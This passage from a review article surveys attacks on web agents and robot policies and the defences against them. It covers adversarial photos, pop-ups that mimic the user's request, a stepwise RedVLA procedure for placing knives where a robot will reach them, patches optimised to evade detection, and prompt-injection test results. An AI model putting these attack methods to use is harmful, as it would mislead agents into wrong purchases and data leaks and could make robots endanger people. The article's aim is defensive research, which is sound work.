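The first defences tried were two warning prompts. One told the agent to trust the screenshot over the text when the two disagreed, and to ignore adversarial instructions. The other was stricter and told it to stop immediately if it noticed a disagreement or an adversarial instruction. Neither made the agent more robust. Such a warning helps only if the model notices the contradiction, which may be hard when the photo is a small part of the screenshot.

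Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text lowered attack success to 27.5%, a difference of seven tasks out of 200 that could be due to chance. Paraphrasing might weaken a carefully worded command, but it doesn't correct a false price.

Consistency Check worked much better against the captioner attack than against WebMirage. GPT-4o captioned each image separately, and its caption replaced LLaVA's if the two disagreed. This nearly stopped the attack, because GPT-4o usually correctly describes an image optimised to fool LLaVA.

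An attacker can switch to the CLIP attack, which corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions. Wu and colleagues therefore give 38% as the upper limit for attack success against this defence. Like self-captioning, the defence is also resource-intensive.

### Training the agent against attacks

Training can also teach the whole agent to keep to the user's task on a manipulated page. *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks that insert HTML and CSS into the page, such as a fake error message that asks for an email address. The same false content appears in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. The attack succeeds if the agent reveals private data such as a password.

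False content on a web page is a different threat from an altered photo, though its visible part also matters. In a preliminary test with Gemma-3-27B, the attacker obtained the data in 24.1% of runs when the false content appeared only in the accessibility tree, 34.4% when it appeared only in the screenshot, and 35.7% when it appeared in both.

The training has three stages:

1. A smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, learns from successful runs by the larger one.
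2. It learns to take the same action on an attacked page as on the clean version. Another model, which sees both versions, writes reasoning for it that sticks to the task and never mentions the attack.
3. The model plays both agent and attacker in reinforcement learning. The agent gets a reward only if it completes the task without revealing data, so refusing to act doesn't pay.

Liu, Li and colleagues then tested the agent under attack on 100 VisualWebArena tasks and on unseen tasks from MiniWob++, a set of simple web exercises:

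| Defence | VisualWebArena: data revealed | VisualWebArena: task completed | MiniWob++: data revealed | MiniWob++: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 6.2% | 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Safety prompt | 8.2% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Training | 21.4% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 25.7% |
| Both | 7.2% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 25.0% |

Training roughly halved the leaks on both sets. It clearly raised task completion on MiniWob++, but the rise on VisualWebArena was about four tasks and could be due to chance.

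The safety prompt alone prevented more leaks than training did. Liu, Li and colleagues argue that the prompt made the agent too cautious to act on VisualWebArena. The evidence is thin, since the difference is about three tasks and the prompt didn't lower completion on MiniWob++.

These results don't show that the training would stop WebMirage. The agent learned to ignore foreign forms and messages, and an altered product photo adds neither to the page. The goals also differ, since the attacker in these tests tried to steal data and WebMirage makes the agent buy the wrong item.

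Defences trained on a fixed set of attacks can also fail once the attacker adapts. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) cites cases where attackers got past two such defences against text injection, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, by optimising their attacks against the trained models. Its method therefore trains the agent and the attacker against each other in a simulated web.

A separate guard model can face the same problem. According to *WARD*, existing guards for web agents often raise false alarms, slow down every step and can be attacked themselves. The *WARD* guard trains against an attacker that adapts to it, but it too addresses prompt injection.

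### Covering a patch in the robot's view

Simple filters are unlikely to do much against a patch, because it can have strong colours and large shapes. Wang and colleagues, who compute a patch from only the beginning of a robot's run, tested JPEG compression and blur as defences. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes the protection as limited.

A defence can instead find the patch and cover it. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this using OpenVLA's own attention. It looks for parts of the image that keep attracting attention, and discounts those where the joint readings place the robot's arm. It then tries nine ways of editing each suspicious region, including grey fill, blur and filling in from the surrounding pixels. It favours edits that reduce the model's attention to the region and make the model more certain of its next movement.

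These are OpenVLA's average success rates over the four LIBERO suites:

| In the camera view | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Plain grey square | 67.9% | 59.2% |
| Discrepancy patch | 0.0% | 52.9% |
| EDPA patch | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| Direction patch | 8.8% | 38.3% |

PAD, an older method that needs a separate segmentation model, reached 40.8% against the discrepancy patch.

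RECLAIM probably lowers success on long tasks. Without a patch, success on LIBERO-Long fell from 50% to 30% when the defence was used, but this is a difference of only four runs out of 20. Tests with a plain grey square and with a patch of shuffled pixels give stronger evidence. RECLAIM lowered success on long tasks by 25 percentage points in both tests, with 60 runs in each condition.

RECLAIM also raised the average decision time from 265 to 549 milliseconds. Most of the extra time falls on every 20th step, when the program evaluates new edits and takes 5.9 seconds. A simulator waits for the decision, but a real arm would have to pause. Zhu and colleagues used patches prepared in advance, so their results don't show what an attacker could do by optimising a patch against RECLAIM.

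Detecting a patch isn't enough if the correction that follows is weak. Horiba and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal values of π0.5 to detect a discrepancy patch that appeared ten times during each long task. The classifier caught 84.9% of the attacked inputs and raised a false alarm on 0.7% of the others. After each alarm, the program weakened an internal feature that had tended to activate when a patch was present.

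The defence raised the success rate with the patch present only from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% without a patch. Telling the program exactly when the patch was present did no better (29.2%), so the limiting factor was the correction. Applying the correction all the time lowered success without a patch from 54.4% to 35.2%.

### Masking every possible position

Patch detectors can miss a patch that looks different from the ones they were tested on. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for detection by using a set of masks chosen so that any patch up to a certain size lies completely under at least one of them.

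For each mask, the policy computes a movement from the masked image. The program then adds every mask in turn as a second mask, and the policy computes the movement again. The program accepts the first movement only if all the new ones are close to it. One of the second masks must cover the adversarial patch, so the accepted movement is close to one that the patch could not have influenced.

This guarantee holds for any patch within the size limit, even if the attacker knows the defence. But it ensures only that the movements agree. The mask over the patch may also hide the bowl, and the policy may then make the same wrong movement each time. Guaranteeing task success also requires assuming that the policy completes the task with two masks on the image.

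If no movement passes, the program still returns one, without a certificate. The method can also be slow. With nine masks, a decision could take up to 90 runs of the policy, or about 15 seconds at OpenVLA's usual speed, though the program stops checking a mask as soon as one comparison fails.

### Comparing the camera with the joint sensors

A patch can change where a robot's arm appears to be, but it can't change the readings from the arm's joints. Wang, Xu and Li built a defence on this difference. From the joint readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's position, a program calculates which image squares should show the arm. It then checks which squares have arm-like features, and measures the mismatch as

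$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,\min_{j\in\text{arm}}\lVert p_k-p_j\rVert^2}$$

where $p_k$ is the position of square $k$, $\pi_k$ is its share of the total arm-likeness, and the minimum is over the squares where the arm should be. If all the arm-like features are in the right place, $D$ is zero. If a tenth of the total lies on a patch 100 pixels from the arm, $D$ is about 32 pixels. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the program hides the squares that contribute most to it from the encoder's attention until $D$ is low enough.

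The average success rates on LIBERO were:

| In the camera view | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defended | π0, no defence | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| EDPA patch | 0.3% | 62.0% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
| VLA-Hijack patch | 2.0% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| Second robot arm | 4.0% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 83.0% |

The joint readings help with the second arm. Wang, Xu and Li measured how often each detector rated an attacked frame as more suspicious than a clean one, where guessing would give 50%. On OpenVLA, four of the five image-only detectors scored between 50% and 53% for the second arm and the fifth scored 78%, while the joint comparison scored 97%.

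In another test of the defence, a real WidowX arm had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a direction patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The test covered only one task, but the improvement from 5 to 16 successes is unlikely to be due to chance.

An attacker who knew the defence did no better in their test. They added $D$ to the objective of a discrepancy patch, so that the patch was also optimised to avoid detection. As the patch became harder to detect, it became less harmful, until it did about as much damage as random noise. This is stronger evidence than results with old patches, though it covers only OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial.

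Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that their defence misses attacks that change how the policy sees the target object but leave the arm's features alone, because these cause no mismatch. A patch stuck to the arm could also be hard to catch, because its arm-like features would appear where the arm should be. Yan and colleagues used such a patch to make OpenVLA fail every run, but Wang, Xu and Li didn't test their defence against one.

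### Comparing several cameras

A robot could compare the views from its cameras in a similar way, since a patch may be prominent in one view and barely visible in another. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists consistency between sensors as a general defence.

The evidence that comparing camera views could help detect attacks is indirect. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes attacks on a system with one wrist camera and two external ones. The attack's objective weighted all the views equally. In some cases, the attack changed the wrist view greatly but the external views very little, and the estimated gripper position stayed close to the correct one. An attacker could choose a different weighting, and the experiment didn't test a detector that compares the views.

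Comparing views from several cameras may also fail to expose an attack that uses a real object, because the views would all correctly show the object as present. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports that flat patches lose much of their effect when the camera moves with the robot. Its attack instead puts an optimised texture on a three-dimensional object, which keeps misleading the policy from different angles.

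### When detection comes too late

Removing a patch doesn't undo the movements it has already caused. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, ran OpenVLA-OFT on long LIBERO tasks with an EDPA patch, removed the patch after different delays and let the robot continue. For comparison, they added random errors of the same size to the robot's movements in other runs. These are the shares of runs that still succeeded:

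| Time since the patch began to affect movements | After the patch | After random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9% | 97.4% |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 97.3% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 93.2% |
| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 89.9% |

The patch did far more lasting damage than equally large random errors, so a defence has to react quickly. RECLAIM checks for new patches only every 20 steps, or once a second at the simulator's usual speed.

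Wu, Guo and colleagues also trained the policy to recover while the patch stays in view. When the retrained policy took over after 0.4 seconds, success on long tasks rose from 7.7% to 47.4%, but it helped much less when it took over later.

### Limits on speed, force and workspace

The robot defences so far try to help the robot complete its task despite an attack. Limits on speed, force and workspace only reduce the harm a wrong movement can do. Halving an arm's speed, for example, cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. The arm's controller can enforce these limits whatever movement the policy outputs, and an altered image can't change them if the controller doesn't use the camera.

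None of these robot studies tests such limits against adversarial images, but the attack results suggest that the limits wouldn't prevent task failure. OpenVLA's action bins already limit each movement to the range common in its training data, yet it failed every run with a discrepancy patch. The robot in the *DRIFT* experiments failed by closing its gripper too early, which needn't break any limit on speed or workspace, and a robot that freezes doesn't break any either.

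A robot could also stop whenever it detects an attack. In the yellow duck trials, the detector raised an alarm in all 20 attacked runs. Stopping each time would have prevented further wrong movements, but the robot would have completed none of the 20 tasks instead of 16. An attacker could also easily halt the robot with any patch that triggers the alarm.

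## How far the experiments apply to deployed systems

An altered image does harm only if several conditions are met. The attacker must know enough about the model to design the image and have a way to put it in front of the agent. The alteration must survive disruptions such as compression on a website or changing light in a kitchen. The agent's output must then lead to an action whose consequences nobody prevents or reverses.

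Most experiments test part of this sequence and assume the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that an altered product photo fits the model behind 30% of shopping agents and that 20% of those agents reach the page. The perturbation survives the site's processing in 75% of cases, 90% of the remaining agents choose the item, and 95% of those complete the purchase. The attack then works on

$$0.30 \times 0.20 \times 0.75 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.038$$

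or about 4% of all shopping agents, although an experiment on the choice alone would give 90%. But one photo can reach many agents. With 10,000 of them, the seller would still gain about 385 purchases. Someone who wants to disrupt one particular robot may get only a few chances.

### Which steps researchers have tested

The largest gap in the web-agent experiments is that none measured the actions of an agent running a current commercial model. WebMirage got agents to complete purchases, but only with open models. Zhao and colleagues and Shahgir and colleagues misled current commercial models, but measured only descriptions. The test with the altered watch photo went further, but only as far as a recommendation. Wu and colleagues tested commercial models inside working agents, but those models are now old. These results don't show how often an optimised photo would make a current commercial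 agent buy the wrong product.

A seller can easily upload an adversarial photo, but the perturbation may not survive the upload. WebMirage mostly withstood JPEG compression in a test, but a live site may also crop, shrink and convert a photo. Some perturbations are much more fragile. Navot's *Magnetic Ads*, a student project at the University of Washington, altered advertisements so that a small detection model mistook them for buttons such as "Add to Cart". The altered ads stopped working at a different screen resolution.

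Researchers have tested the physical step more thoroughly with robots. Printed patches have made several real arms fail more often, usually when the attacker had the weights of the policy or of a closely related model. Studies of attacks on the camera stream assume that the attacker has access to it. Robot safety testing in general is also done mostly in simulation. Li and colleagues list 17 representative benchmarks, 15 of which run only in simulation. The other two include physical tests, but with spoken or written instructions rather than images.

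### Pop-ups that anyone can read

An attacker may not need optimised pixels. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) drew ordinary pop-ups on the agent's screen. Each had a short phrase to attract attention, an instruction to click and a banner reading "OK". If the agent also received a text outline of the screen, the pop-up's description in that outline repeated the phrase and the instruction.

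"Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups" tested five commercial models from 2024 on 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena. On average, clicks on a pop-up made up 92.7% of the attacked agents' actions in OSWorld and 73.1% in VisualWebArena.

These figures are shares of actions, not of tasks. The experiment ignored each click on a pop-up and let the agent continue, so an agent that kept clicking could add many clicks to the total in one task. With numbered elements on the screen, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate in OSWorld fell from 52% to 8%, while GPT-4o's in VisualWebArena fell from 63.9% to 45.8%. Many of the VisualWebArena tasks took five steps or fewer, so the agent could still finish after several wasted clicks. A real pop-up might open a malicious site on the first click, which could cause harm even if the agent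 went on to finish the task.

The attacker in the main test also knew what the user had asked for. The phrase on the pop-up summarised that request, for example an order to change a username. When Zhang and colleagues took this knowledge away, the share of actions that were clicks on a pop-up changed as follows:

| Phrase on the pop-up | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, numbered elements | VisualWebArena, numbered elements |
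|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| False virus warning | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Guess based on the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |

The OSWorld results are for GPT-4-Turbo and the VisualWebArena results are for GPT-4o. An advertiser who can't see the user's request would do much worse on the shopping and forum sites than the 73.1% result. A false virus warning worked well on the agent that saw only screenshots, perhaps because the agent tried to deal with the warning before starting the user's task.

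Other details mattered less. With "OK" replaced by "ADVERTISEMENT", between 56.7% and 77.9% of actions were still clicks on the pop-up, and telling the agent to ignore pop-ups barely helped. These models are two years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, but they show that a simple visible attack could work on commercial models without using gradients.

### Deceptive signs and ordinary objects

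The survey by Li and colleagues describes attacks that put printed text or a malicious sign in a robot's workspace, much as a pop-up puts text in front of a web agent. The robot may treat the text as an instruction because it can't reliably tell the user's wishes from other text in view. Ignoring all text wouldn't solve this, since a robot should heed a sign saying that the floor is wet. These attacks can work only on a policy that reads the text and lets it affect the robot's movement. The survey gives no success rates for them, so it doesn't show how they compare with an optimised patch.

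An attacker could also use an object with no writing or special pattern. In April 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, presented a method for finding places where an everyday object makes a robot do something unsafe. It works in four steps:

1. The program records the robot's path during a normal run and finds where the gripper travels, grasps things or moves back and forth.
2. It puts a risky object, such as a knife, in one of these regions. The original task must remain possible.
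3. The robot runs the task again. If it doesn't do the unsafe thing, the program moves the object about a centimetre towards the point where the gripper came nearest to it, or towards the place where the gripper closed.
4. The program repeats this until the unsafe event happens, for up to ten rounds.

The attack needs no gradients or model weights, but the attacker must be able to watch the robot repeat its task. In LIBERO simulation, the rate of unsafe episodes ranged from 64.9% with OpenVLA to 95.5% with π0.5. More capable policies generally had more unsafe episodes, because a robot that reliably reaches its target also reliably reaches a knife lying on it. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, completed far more ordinary tasks than OpenVLA, but 90.5% of its episodes were unsafe.

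The rates describe scenes that the program searched for, so they don't measure the risk from random clutter. Zhang and colleagues confirmed in advance that each scene could cause the unsafe event with at least one policy, and random positions were less effective. Before any adjustment to the policy under test, the scenes caused the event in 38.7% to 57.0% of single trials, depending on the policy. An attacker who could place the object only once might expect a success rate closer to those figures.

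The method also worked on a real Franka arm controlled by π0 and π0.5. On three tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, the policies normally succeeded more than 90% of the time. The experimenters then added only kitchen objects to the scene, either laying a knife on the target object or standing cups along the arm's path. The robot picked up the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. Ten trials per task is a small sample, but the effect is large.

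One guard monitors π0's internal features and stops the robot when they indicate danger. It lowered the rate of unsafe episodes from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones. It also lowered success on ordinary tasks, by about 4 percentage points when they were familiar and 10 when they were new.

Many of these events could happen without an attacker. Someone who leaves a knife on a plate could cause the same accident by mistake, so ordinary clutter is also a safety problem for household robots.

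### Would attackers bother with optimised images?

The pop-up researchers argue for simpler attacks because gradient-based ones can take thousands of optimisation steps and transfer less well to commercial models. They also argue that an attack needn't be invisible if the agent works with little or no supervision, because people are unlikely to notice it.

In three other cases, attackers used words or familiar tricks, mostly without access to model weights. Navot made plain ads with fake page elements that fooled GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Molmo in three out of three attempts, after fewer than five trial queries per model. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a rewritten product description accounted for most of the effect, and the altered photo added little. VentureBeat describes a demonstration by PromptArmor in which hidden text in a file made the commercial agent Claude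 Cowork send out private data.

Subtle changes to an image may help an attack get past people and filters before an agent sees it. Navot argues that website operators screen advertisements for deceptive content, so they may reject a fake button but accept an ordinary-looking ad with altered pixels. A program that searches for suspicious text would find nothing in that ad. A seller trying to manipulate an agent has a similar reason to be subtle, since human customers see the same listing and can report an obvious trick.

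Navot's own experiment is only weak evidence for the reply. The nearly invisible ads fooled a small detector trained on about 60 screenshots, and making them required access to the detector's gradients. One of the better ads took only about 20 minutes to compute on a laptop, but a larger agent would need more computation. WebMirage is stronger evidence, because a defence that rates the risk of each click didn't reduce the attack's success at all.

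The better method depends on what the attacker wants. Someone spreading malware may not mind if a site removes the ad after a day, but a seller who wants agents to prefer a product for months has more to gain from a photo that looks normal. Optimised images may also become more attractive to attackers as developers get better at blocking written instructions, though these experiments did not test that.

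Subtlety matters less around robots, where the attack can be a large coloured patch in plain view on the table. A cup or knife would look less suspicious in a kitchen, but the RedVLA program adjusts the object's position to each task, whereas one patch design can work in many scenes. An attacker who can place something in the room only once, without watching the robot first, might therefore still choose a patch.

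### What Anthropic tests and publishes

Developers' own tests could show how well finished products resist such attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes prompt injection tests on agents that operate a computer or browser. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent processes.

In a computer-use test, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan refined its attacks against the same 14 scenarios it was tested on, with 200 attempts at each. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), compared with 2.50% for the previous model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic considers this test generous to the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target setup and risks discovery with each attempt.

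The browser test had 110 scenarios in which the agent encountered an attack in a screenshot or while reading the page. Each scenario was tried ten times, and 2.64% of attempts succeeded when Anthropic turned off the extra safeguards. None succeeded with "auto mode", which inspects incoming content for injected instructions and blocks potentially dangerous actions. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes in 110 would be compatible with up to about 2.7% of scenarios being vulnerable. The attacks came from tests against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode.

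Testing a model alone isn't enough, because the product passes a request to an older Claude model when certain safety filters react. Without safeguards, those older models accounted for 21 of the 29 successful browser attacks, although they answered in only about 16% of attempts. An attacker who could trigger the switch deliberately would face a weaker model than the one the user had chosen.

A separate benchmark run by Gray Swan suggests that screens are harder to defend than other inputs. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and never in other tool use. For models from other developers, the overall rate ranged from 9.2% to more than 50% in most cases.

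These results are encouraging for defence against attacks that contain instructions, but we can't assume they apply to altered photos. The card's section on prompt injection describes no test with optimised pixels. An altered product photo contains no instruction and leads only to an ordinary click. Auto mode might still catch some of these attacks, but that would need testing.

Results for other Claude models are similar. According to The Decoder, no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, although OpenAI had acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The September figures don't describe Anthropic's newest model. In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed a newer card, which also has a section on prompt injection.

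### What a lack of incident reports could show

Researchers staged the attacks in these studies. The studies don't show that anyone has used an optimised image against a deployed agent or robot, or that such an image has caused any real loss or injury.

Even a complete lack of public reports of attacks would be hard to interpret. If a shopping agent buys a suitable blanket from the wrong seller, the user may never notice. A user who does notice will probably assume the agent made an ordinary mistake. To trace the purchase to an adversarial photo, an investigator would need the image as the agent saw it and the same version of the model, and would have to check whether the agent chooses differently with a clean photo.

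Suppose that 50 attacks took place and that investigators correctly trace 1% of them. The probability that no report appears is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

so silence would be the likeliest outcome. If investigators traced 10%, the probability would fall to about 0.5%, and silence would be good evidence against 50 attacks. A lack of reports therefore means more where failures attract attention, as when a robot injures someone, than where they look like routine shopping errors.

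A marketplace could look for patterns that no single user can see. If four similar blankets suit the same requests but agents buy one of them 80% of the time, the site could replace that blanket's photo and check whether its sales change. The site would have to keep the description the same, because a persuasive description could also cause the imbalance.

If few web agents can make payments without approval and few robots running vision-language-action policies work near strangers, a lack of incidents may only mean that attackers have had little reason to try.

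### How serious one wrong action can be

Task failures in simulation don't show that these attacks would cause injury, so the severity of the attacks is open to doubt. In a failed LIBERO run, the arm may have stopped, missed the bowl by a centimetre or swept it off the table, and the failure rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of collision rates, which count a light scrape the same as a severe impact. They describe a navigation benchmark, CostNav, that subtracts the cost of damage from the value of the completed task. By that measure, a delivery worth $10 that causes $200 of damage would count as a loss of $190.

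A robot can complete its task and still do something dangerous. In RedVLA's scenes, π0.5 completed 62.1% of tasks, and 95.5% of episodes included the unsafe event, so at least 57.6% of episodes were both successful and unsafe. Measuring only task failure would have missed the danger in those episodes.

How badly a robot can hurt someone depends largely on its setting. Industrial robots can cause severe injuries, but standards such as ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 set requirements for limiting force, monitoring speed and stopping safely. Homes are less predictable and may contain children, hot surfaces and sharp tools. Limits on force also help there, but a slow arm holding a knife can still cut someone.

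For a web agent, the severity of an attack depends on what the agent has permission to do. A user can usually return the wrong product but may be unable to undo a payment to a criminal or the theft of a login key, so even a low success rate matters if the agent can take such actions without the user's approval. An attack that succeeds once in 1,000 tasks causes an average loss of three cents per task if each success costs $30, but $5 per task if each success transfers $5,000.

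Asking the user to approve each payment would prevent some of these losses, particularly large transfers to unknown recipients. It would do less against an altered product photo, because the user would see a genuine listing for a red blanket at a reasonable price and might well approve it.
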